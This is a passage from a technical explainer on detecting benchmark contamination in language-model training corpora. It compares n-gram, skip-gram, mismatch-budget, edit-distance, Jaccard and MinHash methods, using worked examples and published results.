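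Stock phrases also cause false alarms. Singh and colleagues found them especially often in mathematical word problems, where snippets such as "a mosaic with chips of" matched unrelated text. When OpenAI removed benchmark text from GPT-3's corpus, it ignored 13-grams that matched more than ten documents, because most were cultural phrases, legal boilerplate or similar text. But this rule also ignores a test question copied on 11 websites, which a model is more likely to memorise because it sees the question repeatedly.

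OpenAI at first deleted every document that contained a match, but this removed whole books. If a test passage taken from Wikipedia quoted one line of a novel, the entire novel would be deleted. The team later cut out only the match and some surrounding text, and deleted a document only if this split it into more than ten pieces.

Multiple-choice items can match on their answer options alone. Suppose an exam repeatedly offers "Both statements are true", "Both statements are false" and "Only the first statement is true". Together these have 14 words, so a web page that includes any one of the questions with its options shares a 13-gram with all of them. Leaving out the options, as OpenAI did for some of GPT-4's exams, avoids this. Singh and colleagues kept only the correct option, which still lets a common answer match by itself.

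False positives also become more likely as the corpus grows. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) applies GPT-3's rule to a corpus almost five times as large as GPT-3's and warns of this. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, reports matches for 96 percent of the items in the first part of ANLI, a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, while OpenAI had found matches for 20 percent. The two teams used different splits of the benchmark, 1,000 items each, but such a wide gap is probably due more to the corpora. A larger corpus contains more leaked questions, more source passages and more coincidences, and a rule that needs only one shared n-gram doesn't distinguish between them.

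A stricter threshold removes some of these matches, but choosing one is hard. Jiang and colleagues applied versions of PaLM's and Llama 2's rules to training documents instead of test items. With one benchmark and a run length of 6, raising the Llama 2 rule's threshold from 70 to 80 percent reduced the flagged share of the corpus from 76 to 43 percent. They found no settings that suited every dataset. They also object that a token's meaning can change with context, so counting shared tokens can flag text unrelated to the item.

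### Judging a rule by test scores

Without a complete list of the leaked items, researchers can't calculate a rule's recall or precision directly, but they can check whether a model does better on the items the rule flags. If it does, the rule may have found items that the model learned in training.

Meta did this for Llama 2 with four overlapping groups: items with a token score below 20 percent, those at 20 percent or above, those below 80 percent and those at 80 percent or above. For each group, it computed

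Z = (average score in the group − expected average) ÷ standard deviation of that average,

where the expected average is that of a random group of the same size. Meta concluded that contamination had affected a benchmark only if Z was beyond 2 in either direction for all four groups. Two benchmarks met this condition: HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and the humanities part of MMLU. On HellaSwag, the 70-billion-parameter model answered 80 percent of the clean items correctly and 92 percent of the dirty ones. The humanities questions also affected this model's result on MMLU as a whole, but its score on the clean items was only 0.9 points below its overall score.

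Singh and colleagues used the same idea to compare rules. For each rule, they calculated the estimated performance gain:

estimated performance gain = score on all items − score on the items not flagged.

Suppose that 100 items of a 1,000-item benchmark have leaked, and a model solves 90 percent of those and 60 percent of the rest. It scores 63 percent overall. If a search flags exactly the leaked items, the model scores 60 percent on the unflagged ones, so the estimated gain from leakage is 3 points. If the search finds only half of the leaked items, the other half raise the score on unflagged items to 61.6 percent, and the estimated gain falls to 1.4 points. False positives do less damage. If the search finds all the leaked items but also flags 200 clean ones of average difficulty, the estimate is still 3 points, but it is less certain because it is based on fewer items.

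To allow for this uncertainty, Singh and colleagues divided each gain by its standard error, σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of scores on the whole benchmark and N is the number of unflagged items. They then chose the threshold that maximized this ratio, the z-score. In the example, a perfect search would have a z-score of only 1.9, just under the usual cutoff for significance. A real gain of 3 points can therefore go undetected in a benchmark of 1,000 items.

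The study covered 13 benchmarks and seven models: four sizes of Llama 1 (7 to 65 billion parameters) and three of Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion). The two families were trained on different corpora, and the researchers had access to both. They tested four scores: N-gram match, which PaLM's developers used; Token-Match and Token-Extend, the two versions of the token score described above; and Longest match, which was new. The table shows the number of models, out of seven, for which each score produced a significant gain at its best settings.

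| Benchmark | N-gram match | Token-Match | Token-Extend | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| HellaSwag | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| PIQA | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| TriviaQA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| HumanEval | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| MMLU | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MBPP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MATH | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Natural Questions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DM Contest, COPA, SIQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
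| All pairs of model and benchmark | 37 | 36 | 33 | 54 |

Longest match found a significant gain in 54 pairs, 17 more than the next best score. Eleven of the 17 come from GSM8K, MBPP and MATH, where no other score found a significant gain. All eleven are in Llama models. This fits the researchers' explanation that counting only one run prevents stock phrases from adding up. The counts are not very precise, though. On MATH, the Llama model with 7 billion parameters has a significant gain and the one with 13 billion does not, even though their results are almost the same across thresholds.

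Longest match did worse than the other scores at most thresholds on HellaSwag and, to a lesser degree, on PIQA, a benchmark of practical questions about everyday objects. For both benchmarks, the researchers took the answer the model rated most probable. A familiar phrase may make an answer more probable even if the model has never seen the question, so several short matches in the correct answer could raise the model's score. The researchers doubt that such matches should count as contamination.

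For the best score on each benchmark, the best thresholds ranged from 0.04 to 0.40, much lower than the published thresholds of 0.7 for PaLM and 0.8 for Llama 2's dirty items. They were around 0.1 on MMLU and between 0.10 and 0.12 on GSM8K. The edited baker item, with a longest match of 48 percent, would exceed all of these thresholds. A single 8-token match would flag any GSM8K item of up to about 65 tokens, so the only matching problems left unflagged are longer ones in which a small part matches.

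Below the best threshold, the estimated gain often fell as the rule flagged more items, which Singh and colleagues interpret as a sign of false positives. But the gain falls only when the newly flagged items are harder for the model than the ones that remain. Flagging clean items of average difficulty wouldn't lower it, as the example above shows. Long word problems could lower the gain, since they contain more n-grams that might match by chance and may also be harder to solve.

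Shorter n-grams worked better on nearly all the benchmarks. On PIQA, with n-gram match and the largest Llama model, reducing n from 10 to 8 raised the share of items with any match from 33.8 to 67.9 percent, and the estimated gain rose too. The researchers conclude that a longer n misses items from which the model benefits. Because a model should memorise repeated text more easily, they also tried counting only n-grams that occurred at least 5, 10, 20 or 100 times in the corpus. This either added more misses than it removed false alarms or made no difference, so they recommend counting even a single occurrence.

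When each benchmark was checked against the Llama corpus using the best score and threshold for that benchmark, more than half of the items were contaminated in 8 of the 13 benchmarks. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain from contamination was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 18 on HumanEval, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. For the Pythia models, gains ranged from about 2 to 8 points. Singh and colleagues argue that developers had underestimated the effect of contamination because their rules missed too many contaminated items or flagged too many clean ones.

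OpenAI suggested that the differences it found with GPT-3 were small either because its rule had greatly overestimated contamination or because contamination had little effect. Singh and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the rule left leaked items in the clean group. Each explanation can be true for different benchmarks. A rule that requires one matching 13-gram can miss a short leaked question with a changed word, and can flag a long passage from Wikipedia because of one short overlap.

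### Leaked items or easy items

A model may do better on flagged items because they are easier. OpenAI suspected this of PIQA, where GPT-3's rule flagged 29 percent of the items and the model scored 3 points lower on the unflagged items than on the whole benchmark. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, although it had much less capacity to memorise. The crowd workers who wrote the items had copied some material from websites, and the copied items may have been easier. OpenAI could not prove this and marked the result with an asterisk. PIQA is therefore weak evidence that n = 8 finds more real leaks than n = 10, although Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern on most other benchmarks.

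GPT-3's results on anagrams are a clearer case. On one anagram test, the model solved 76 percent of the 705 flagged items, 37 percent of the others and 40 percent overall. The estimated performance gain is 2.8 points, with a z-score of about 5.5, well above the averages that Singh and colleagues report for GSM8K and HumanEval. But when OpenAI inspected the matches from its word puzzles, most were trivial puzzles, such as a palindrome to be reversed, rather than leaked solutions. By Singh and colleagues' standard, a rule that finds easy puzzles would pass as a good detector of contamination.

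Singh and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They say that their method is suitable only for comparing scores that could plausibly detect contamination, and that a score which only found easy items would be unlikely to work across many benchmarks. This is a reasonable defence of their ranking, since all four scores look for shared text and are applied to the same items, but it does less to support the size of the gains. Longest match could still be the best of the four even if half of its 18-point gain on HumanEval came from easier items.

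Item length could also affect the ranking. A single 8-token match gives a 20-token item a score of 40 percent and a 100-token item a score of 8 percent. Longest match therefore tends to flag short items first, whereas the other scores can count several matches in a long item. If short mathematics problems are easier, some of the extra gains on GSM8K and MATH may come from length. Comparing flagged and unflagged items of equal length would test this. Another check would be to test a model trained on a different corpus. If it also did better on the flagged items, they are probably easier.

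A model can also score lower on the flagged questions. On 100 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-4 answered 64 percent of the flagged questions correctly and 84 percent of the others. Removing the flagged questions raised its score by almost 8 points. Contamination is very unlikely to have made the model worse at these questions, so the flagged ones were probably harder or differed in some other way. Across all the exams, OpenAI found that removing flagged questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them, and concluded that contamination had little effect on the results. The LSAT result weakens that argument, because such a large difference in difficulty could hide a real gain from contamination.

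A leak can also leave scores unchanged. OpenAI found substantial real contamination in LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but GPT-3's score on the clean items was within half a point of its overall score. Singh and colleagues found that their most lenient settings could flag up to about 90 percent of GSM8K, MBPP or MATH as appearing in Pythia's corpus, with no gain in the models' scores. Their method counts all such items as false positives, although they note that the Pythia models may have been unable to memorise them. A rule that flags nearly everything also leaves few clean items for comparison, as on QuAC, where GPT-3's rule left 38 out of 7,353.

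Both families of models in the study date from 2023, and Singh and colleagues tested them before the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The Olmo 3 team later tested the premise more directly on newer models, using the matched training runs described above to compare models trained with and without the matching text. Removing the matches lowered scores on some benchmarks but not on GSM8K.

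Spiesberger and colleagues further trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on exact copies of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the copied half and by 6.5 on the other. If the two halves were equally difficult to begin with, the whole benchmark's score rose by 9 points. A perfect search would flag the copied half, and the estimated performance gain would be 2.5 points (9 minus 6.5), less than a third of the real increase. On MuSR's murder mysteries, both halves improved by about 20 points, so the estimate would be close to zero.

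In these experiments, the training copies included worked solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. These solutions may have taught Olmo 3 methods that also worked on the other half. A bare question and answer copied from a web page might not have the same effect. But if leaked items help with the rest of a benchmark, even a rule with perfect recall and precision will underestimate how much contamination raised the score.

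## Skip-grams and mismatch budgets

The scores described so far use exact matches, so a changed word always ends a match. Skip-grams let a match leave words out, and mismatch budgets let it include a few differing words. Papers on contamination often call both methods skip-grams, although the two methods handle different edits.

### k-skip-n-grams

*A Closer Look at Skip-gram Modelling* (Guthrie, Allison and colleagues, 2006) examined how many more of the word sequences in a new document a corpus would cover if its n-grams could skip words. Language is so varied that even a very large corpus lacks most of the sequences a writer could produce, and this problem, rather than benchmarks, motivated the study.

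A k-skip-n-gram is n words in their original order, with at most k words left out between the first and the last. If the words stand at positions i₁ < i₂ < … < iₙ, the condition is

(iₙ − i₁ + 1) − n ≤ k.

Since k is a maximum, the ordinary n-grams are included. The usual example is the sentence "Insurgents killed in ongoing fighting", which a software test published by win-builder (2026) attributes to the 2006 paper. For n = 3 and k = 2 the documentation of NLTK, a Python library for language processing, lists ten skip-grams:

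| Words left out | Skip-grams |
|---|---|
| 0 | insurgents killed in; killed in ongoing; in ongoing fighting |
| 1 | insurgents killed ongoing; insurgents in ongoing; killed in fighting; killed ongoing fighting |
| 2 | insurgents killed fighting; insurgents in fighting; insurgents ongoing fighting |

These are all the ways to choose three words from five, because three words and two skips can span the whole sentence.

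Here, k limits the total number of words skipped across all gaps, but Vowpal Wabbit, a machine-learning library, applies k to each gap separately. Its 1-skip-3-grams of a, b, c, d, e, f include "ace", which skips two letters. With n = 8 and k = 4, its skip-grams could span 36 words, more than the whole baker item.

### What the skips cost

To count the skip-grams that start at a given word, keep that word and choose the other n − 1 from the next n + k − 1. The number of ways to do this is

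C(n + k − 1, n − 1) = C(n + k − 1, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For n = 8 and k = 4 this is C(11, 4) = 330, and for n = 13 and k = 4 it is C(16, 4) = 1,820. Starting words near the end of a text have fewer. The table gives the number per starting word and the total for the 31-word baker item.

| k | n = 8, per start | n = 8, whole item | n = 13, per start | n = 13, whole item |
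|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24 | 1 | 19 |
| 1 | 8 | 185 | 13 | 235 |
| 2 | 36 | 801 | 91 | 1,561 |
| 3 | 120 | 2,565 | 455 | 7,385 |
| 4 | 330 | 6,765 | 1,820 | 27,860 |

Memory use and running time depend heavily on whether the program takes skip-grams from the test items or the training text. Consider the earlier search for 10,000 items of this length in a trillion-word corpus, with 13-word windows and k = 4. If only the test items have skips, the index grows from 190,000 hashes to about 279 million. At eight bytes each, they fill 2.2 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can hold, and the program still makes one lookup per position in the corpus. If only the training text has skips, the index stays small but the program makes up to 1,820 lookups per position. If scanning time rose in proportion, the 35-hour scan of the K2-Horizon data estimated earlier would take over seven years on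 one machine. Allowing only a single skip in the training text reduces this to 13 lookups per position.

With skips on both sides and k = 4, the expected number of accidental hits from 64-bit hash collisions rises from 0.01 to about 27,000, so the developer would need to use longer hashes or check the words behind each hit.

Longer hashes don't prevent real coincidences of wording. The unrelated question "How many rolls of film are left in the boxes upstairs?" shares at most five consecutive words with the baker item, "are left in the boxes". But if the program skips "of film", the two share the eight-word sequence "how many rolls are left in the boxes", and an 8-word skip-gram search reports a match. If words occurred independently, allowing skips on one side would multiply the expected number of chance matches by up to 1,820 for n = 13 and k = 4, and allowing them on both sides would multiply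 it by up to 3.3 million. In real text, many matches come from the same passage, so the number of wrongly flagged documents would rise by much less. Even so, a developer who allows skips would probably have to raise n or require several matches.

### Which edits skip-grams recover

If the training copy has an added word, matching it to the test item requires a skip in the training text. A word missing from the copy requires a skip in the test item, and a replaced word requires a skip in both. The table shows one edit of each type to the baker item, with n = 13.

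| Training copy | Windows that match exactly | Skips needed to match across the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "and then sells" (word added) | 7 of 19 | one in the training text |
| "left in boxes" (word missing) | 13 of 19 | one in the test item |
| "sold" for "sells" (word replaced) | 6 of 19 | one in each |

The inserted copy still contains all the item's words in order. When the program skips "then" in the training text, all 19 windows match again. The copy with numbered sentences has no exact 13-word match, but a single skip in the training text restores 18 of the 19 windows. The remaining window crosses both numbers and needs two skips.

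Guthrie and colleagues computed skip-grams, with one to four skips, for the training corpus only, and measured how many ordinary n-grams in the test documents these covered. Some test documents resembled the training text, and others were machine translation output. According to the reading notes of ericaaaaaaaa (2022), in *Paper Reading*, skip-grams were especially helpful when the test documents were similar to the training documents. This is encouraging for contamination searches, since a leaked copy is nearly identical to its original. But the experiment measured coverage for language modelling and did not count false alarms.

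Skipping words in the training text doesn't help match "left in boxes", because the copy lacks the test item's "the". The program has to skip "the" in the test item instead, and the result then matches an ordinary 13-gram of the copy.

The test item has "sells" where the edited copy in the training data has "sold", so each text contains a word that the other lacks. The item has 12 one-skip 13-grams that skip "sells". Each matches a skip-gram from the copy that skips "sold", but none would match if we allowed skips in only one of the texts.

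An exact 13-word search already finds this copy through its six intact windows. Skips help more when a copy has more changes. In the copy that replaces "boxes" with "trays", one skip on each side lets the program join the longest unchanged run, of 12 words, to the "she" that follows "trays". Skips also raise the minimum number of substitutions needed to hide the item completely. With k = 4 on both sides, it rises from two to seven for n = 13 and from three to ten for n = 8, which is too many of the item's 31 words to count as small edits.

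Skip-gram matching still misses some copies. No skip-gram can cross an added phrase longer than k words, and reordering the sentences breaks most of the long matching sequences. A 12-word question has no 13-word skip-grams, just as it has no 13-word windows.

Skips also treat all words alike. If a training problem has the baker sell 5 boxes instead of 7, one skip in each text removes the difference, although the answer changes from 24 rolls to 48. *SoftMatcha 2* classes such cases as "template leakage" and counts them as contamination. A developer looking only for copies of the item would count them as false positives.

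The share of matching n-grams, which PaLM's developers used as a score, doesn't work well for skip-grams. For the edited copy, 6 of the 19 ordinary 13-grams match, or 32 percent. With one skip on each side, 66 of 235 match, or 28 percent. The score falls even though the search is more tolerant, because most of the new skip-grams still contain "sells". Counting the words that lie in at least one match avoids this problem.

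### Llama 2's mismatch budget

Meta used the term "skipgram budget" for a different method. In the contamination appendix of *Llama 2*, a match between a test item and the training data can include up to four mismatched tokens. The first ten tokens and the last token must match.

In seed-and-extend matching, the program finds a short exact match, called the seed, and then compares the two texts one token at a time from there. Each mismatch uses up one unit of the budget. The program stops when the next mismatch would exceed the budget, and drops any mismatches at the end of the match.

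This method takes far fewer computing resources than listing skip-grams because its index needs to hold only exact sequences. Meta used suffix arrays, which list every position in a text in alphabetical order of what follows it. Identical passages are therefore listed together, so a program can find them quickly. Searching the entire training set took about seven hours on an estimated 1,500 cores, including tokenisation.

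With one mismatch allowed, the whole edited copy matches. The seed is the item's first ten words, and the match continues from there to "and". The difference between "sells" and "sold" uses up the mismatch budget, and the remaining 15 words agree. The longest match rises from 15 words to 31, counting the mismatched word.

The inserted copy gains nothing. After "and", the program compares the two texts like this:

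| Test item | sells | 7 | of | them | how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training copy | then | sells | 7 | of | them |

The insertion shifts every later word by one place, so a mismatch budget of four runs out at "them", and a larger one would run out soon after. Matching backwards from the end of the item fails in the same way at "then". The longest match is still 16 words, the length of the part after the insertion. A skip-gram search can find this copy with one skip.

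Meta introduced the budget to allow for differences in how test items are formatted. It covers a line break that replaces a space, if each is one token, but not an added label such as "Question:", an extra blank line or a list number, because these add tokens and shift everything after them.

Even replacing a single word can shift the tokens after it. If the tokenizer stores "boxes" as one token but splits "trays" into two, the replacement counts as a mismatch plus an insertion. Llama 2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so changing "7" to "5" adds one mismatch, but changing "9" to "10" shifts every later token by one position. The effect of a changed number on the mismatch budget therefore depends on whether its digit count changes, which is unrelated to whether the item leaked.

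A match can cover more of an item if it can extend in both directions from its seed. Singh and colleagues extend seeds of eight tokens this way, a procedure they compare to BLAST, a program for matching DNA sequences. If we count words instead of tokens, the copy with trays has only one matching run of at least ten words, the 12 words from "and" to "the". If a match must begin with its seed, as Meta's rule requires, it can extend past the last "trays" to the end of the item and cover 17 of the 31 words. If it can also extend to the left, it crosses the other two changes and covers all 31. By Meta's thresholds, the item would be "dirty" only if the match can extend in both directions.

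A mismatch budget, however large, doesn't help if the search finds no seed to extend. Changing words 8, 16 and 24 of the baker item leaves four runs of seven words, so a search with 8-word seeds misses the copy. An 8-word skip-gram that allows one skip in both the item and the copy would find it, because it can take seven words from one run, skip the changed word, and take the eighth from the next run.

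The shared name has caused some confusion. *Llama 2* calls its matches skipgrams, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* reports that longest match "also allows for skipgram". Cheng and colleagues describe the budget more precisely, as allowing mismatches at certain token positions. Readers can't assume that a search described as using skip-grams tolerated inserted words.

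### What happened when the budget changed

In the comparison of contamination scores described above, Singh and colleagues also tried mismatch budgets from 0 to 5. The choice mattered less than they expected. They ranked each benchmark's items by contamination using Token-Extend, the version of the token score with a mismatch budget, once with a budget of 0 and once with a budget of 5. Across 13 benchmarks and two training corpora, the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.978 to 0.997, where 1 means the orders are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. The estimated performance gain also stayed largely the same.

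The scores themselves did change, and for some items they changed a lot. These are results for the Llama 1 corpus:

| Benchmark | Rank correlation | Average rise in score | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.978 | 0.032 | 0.526 |
| MATH | 0.979 | 0.048 | 0.540 |
| GSM8K | 0.985 | 0.031 | 0.386 |
| HumanEval | 0.986 | 0.059 | 0.255 |
| MMLU | 0.991 | 0.031 | 0.463 |
| PIQA | 0.996 | 0.018 | 0.333 |

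The score of at least one MATH item therefore rose by more than half of the full scale. Singh and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model and benchmark, so a small rise in most scores made little difference to their analysis. With a fixed threshold, such as Meta's 80 percent, an item whose score rises from 0.3 to 0.8 goes from nearly clean to dirty. The mismatch budget could still matter to a developer who reports which items leaked as well as the overall gain.

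Singh and colleagues suspect that the budget had so little effect because it allows only substitutions. They say a better algorithm would also allow insertions and deletions, making it a form of edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. The copy of the baker item with an insertion shows why this could matter, but they did not test their explanation.

The choice of score may be another reason. The published correlations and score changes are for Token-Extend, which a single substitution hardly lowers even without a budget. For the edited baker copy, a budget of one raises Token-Extend only from 30 of 31 words to 31 of 31, while it raises the longest match from 48 to 100 percent. Because a budget can raise longest match more, the rankings under that score, which Singh and colleagues recommend, would probably change more too.

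The exact seed also limits the effect, because a larger budget can lengthen matches the search has already found but can't find new ones. An item with no matching run of eight tokens scores zero whether the budget is 0 or 5. Leaked copies with enough edits to break every seed therefore stay at the bottom of both rankings, which helps keep the correlation high.

One GSM8K question illustrates what a mismatch budget would add. It mentions 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and the closest training text had 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. With a budget of 0, the match stops at the changed number and the item scores 0.115. Singh and colleagues think a match of this kind is unlikely to be a false positive. The two larger Llama models solved the question and the two smaller ones didn't, but this is weak evidence of contamination because it is a single item and larger models solve more problems anyway.

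True skip-grams might be more helpful. They tolerate insertions and deletions and don't need an unbroken seed, so they could give a positive score to items that now score zero and change the ranking. They would also add chance matches, which could hide the benefit. To find out, researchers would have to run skip-grams with skips on each side over the same corpora and compare the estimated gains.

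### What recent searches use instead

Recent decontamination work shows little sign of such a test. *K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, still begins by matching a contiguous 8-gram. Xu and colleagues kept Meta's thresholds of 20 and 80 percent but dropped the mismatch budget, instead computing the share of an item's 50-character strings that occur exactly. *FLUX* (2026), a training corpus paper, used decon to look for exact and near-exact matches in about 62 million documents and flagged 243. It calls the result "contamination-free inputs", but a search of this kind can't establish that.

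Gevers, De Marez and colleagues did want skip-grams. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, checked whether two training corpora contained the 1,267 validation items of WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with a blank to fill in. They expected some copies to contain inserted characters such as LaTeX line breaks. Infini-gram, the search engine they used, finds only exact sequences, so they worked around the limit:

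1. For each item, they found the longest n-gram that occurs in the corpus.
2. They extracted a passage of 100 tokens around each occurrence, and ignored items with more than 100 occurrences.
3. They asked OpenAI's model o1 whether the full sentence appeared in any of the passages.

This is seed-and-extend matching with a language model in place of the token-by-token comparison. The model can handle insertions, such as a line break, without misaligning the rest of the sentence. The method still depends on the seed. If edits leave only common phrases intact, the longest n-gram may occur more than 100 times, in which case the method skips the item.

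The search found 22 items, or 1.7 percent, in the RedPajama corpus and none in The Pile. Each appeared once, in an academic paper. Gevers and colleagues do not report how many of the 22 an exact search would have found, so the benefit of the extra tolerance is unknown. They found no significant evidence that Llama 1 models did better on the leaked items, but a moderate effect would be easy to miss with only 22 items.

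Other developers have moved further from n-grams. *SoftMatcha 2* takes all 10-token strings from a test item and searches for strings with similar meanings, so it can find replaced words without a list of skip-grams. However, each additional token in the query multiplies the number of exact lookups by 2.30 on average, or by 5.17 without the system's methods for discarding unpromising candidates. For the data used in later training stages, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* combines two measures of similarity with a model judge, a language model that decides whether a training sample and a test item match. The similarity measures can flag some false matches because the judge filters them out. A skip-gram search could use a judge in the same way, but it would still have to perform the lookups.

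## Fuzzy matching: edit distance, common subsequences and set similarity

Fuzzy matching scores how similar two strings are, so a copy with one changed word can score almost as high as a perfect copy, depending on the measure. The copy of the baker problem that replaces "sells" with "sold" scores 0.97 on a measure that counts edits and 0.5 on one that compares sets of n-grams, so a threshold that suits one measure may be useless for the other.

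### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A program finds it by filling in a table. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other, then

D(i, j) = min( D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c ),

where c is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they differ. The terms correspond, in order, to deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The last entry in the table is the distance between the whole texts. To turn it into a similarity, developers divide by a length, for example

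similarity = 1 − distance ÷ length of the longer text.

The edited copy has a distance of 1 and a similarity of 30/31, or 0.97. The copy with "and then sells" also has a distance of 1, because the insertion counts as a single edit. Under Llama 2's mismatch budget, the same insertion misaligned every later word. The program can also count edits by character. Changing "sells" to "sold" takes three edits in a text of 139 characters, and inserting a zero-width space takes one.

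A longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the edited copy, the LCS is 30 words, while the longest unbroken match is 15. Developers often divide the LCS by the length of the shorter text, which lets them find an item inside a longer page. But the LCS doesn't penalize gaps, so it can include many coincidental matches. About half of the baker item's words are everyday ones such as "in", "she" and "how", and a long page on any subject may contain most of them in the right order.

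### Comparing sets of n-grams

Two other measures ignore where n-grams occur and compare the sets. If A is the set of n-grams in the test item and B the set in the training document,

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

containment = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A|.

The edited copy shares 16 of its 8-grams with the item, and each text has 8 that the other lacks. The Jaccard similarity is 16/32 = 0.5, well below the common cut-off of 0.8 for near-duplicates. In general, one substitution away from the ends of an L-word text gives

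J = (L + 1 − 2n) ÷ (L + 1),

so a text needs at least 10n − 1 words to stay at 0.8 after one change. That is 79 words for 8-grams and 49 for 5-grams. With 3-grams, the edited baker item reaches 0.81.

Jaccard similarity also falls when the texts differ in length. A 1,000-word page with an intact copy of the baker problem has 993 8-grams, of which 24 belong to the problem. Jaccard similarity is therefore 24/993, or about 0.02, while containment is 24/24, or 1. Containment is calculated like PaLM's n-gram score, but against one document instead of the whole corpus.

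The table applies the four measures to several copies, with words as units and n = 8.

| Training text | Edit similarity | LCS ÷ shorter text | Jaccard | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sold" for "sells" | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "and then sells" | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Trays instead of boxes throughout | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| "carton", "sold" and "still" for words 8, 16 and 24 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
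| Last sentence moved to the front | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Intact copy in a 1,000-word page | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| "5" for "7" (different answer) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Edit distance and LCS handle changed, added and missing words best. The set measures handle a moved sentence better, but they are built on exact n-grams, so three well-placed changes reduce them to zero. Edit distance finds an item in a long page only if the program compares the item with short stretches of the page. None of the measures distinguishes a leaked copy that replaces "sells" with "sold" from a new problem that replaces "7" with "5".

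Containment depends on which text supplies the denominator. *Infini-gram* (2024), a paper on a corpus search engine, describes a filter that discards a document if at least 80 percent of its 13-grams occur in the evaluation set. The filter would discard a page containing only the baker problem, but it would keep a 1,000-word page that includes the problem, because the problem supplies only 19 of the page's 988 13-grams. The filter removed 730,437 of the 931 million documents in the RedPajama corpus, but none of the 476 million in its Common Crawl section. The evaluation texts were documents from another corpus, The Pile, and the rule suits such documents better than short questions.

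Researchers still use thresholds meant for near-duplicate documents to argue that questions have not leaked. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on a self-training method for reasoning models, searches 2.15 million instruction samples for leaks from 800 science questions and a pool of documents, and concludes that there are none at the recommended near-duplicate thresholds. If those thresholds apply to Jaccard similarity, as such thresholds usually do, the check would miss a question quoted in the middle of a long sample.

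### MinHash and banding

*Olmo 3* reports 12.7 billion web documents after the removal of identical copies. These form about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, too many to compute the Jaccard similarity of each. MinHash estimates these similarities from a short summary of each document.

To estimate the Jaccard similarity J of two documents, a program hashes every n-gram in both with the same hash function and keeps only the smallest hash from each document. The smallest hash across both documents is equally likely to belong to any n-gram in their union, and the two documents' minimums match only if both contain that n-gram. The probability of a match is therefore J. Repeating this with 100 different hash functions gives each document 100 numbers, and the share that match estimates J.

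Comparing the summaries pair by pair would still take too long, so the program divides each one into b bands of r numbers and looks for documents with an identical band. All r numbers in a band agree with probability Jʳ, so two documents become candidates with probability

P = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ.

With 20 bands of 5, the chance of becoming a candidate is 47 percent at J = 0.5 and over 99.9 percent at J = 0.8. The edited baker copy would become a candidate about half the time, but the 1,000-word page with an intact copy would become one only about once in six million times.

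Other settings change the cut-off. The Olmo 3 team used 26 bands of 11 with 5-token n-grams. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022), a study of reprinted newspaper articles, used 15 bands of 2 on its largest collection.

| Bands × numbers per band | J = 0.3 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.69 | J = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 2 | 76% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
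| 20 × 5 | 5% | 47% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 26 × 11 | under 0.1% | 1% | 35% | 90% |

The edited baker copy has J = 0.69 with 5-grams, so the Olmo 3 settings would pair it with the original about a third of the time. These misses do little harm there, because the team used MinHash to remove repeated web pages and a different tool to search for test items. Settings can also be too loose. When Silcock and colleagues tried their original hashing parameters on a collection of online news, they got 40 times as many duplicate pairs as with their best scalable method, many of them false, and had to switch to a stricter rule.

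### Selecting candidates

Edit distance is too slow to compute across a whole corpus. Comparing the baker item with one 31-word stretch of text means filling in 31 × 31 = 961 table entries. Comparing 10,000 such items with the text at every position in a trillion-word corpus means filling in 9.6 × 10¹⁸ entries, which would take about 300 years on a processor that fills a billion per second. A version of the algorithm that lets a match start anywhere needs only 31 entries per position for each item. It would still take about 10 years and require 310,000 times as many steps as an n-gram search has lookups.

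Developers therefore run a cheap search first and apply the slower measure only to the candidates it returns. Singh and colleagues did this with their eight-token seeds. The overall recall is

recall = share of leaked copies that become candidates × share of those copies that the measure accepts.

As with those seeds, the second measure can't recover a copy that the first search missed.

Alibaba's filter for its Qwen models is a clear case. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) adds an LCS condition to n-gram matching. After deleting symbols and punctuation, the team removes a training sequence s if there is a test sequence e with

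|LCS(s, e)| ≥ 13 and |LCS(s, e)| ≥ 0.6 × min(|s|, |e|).

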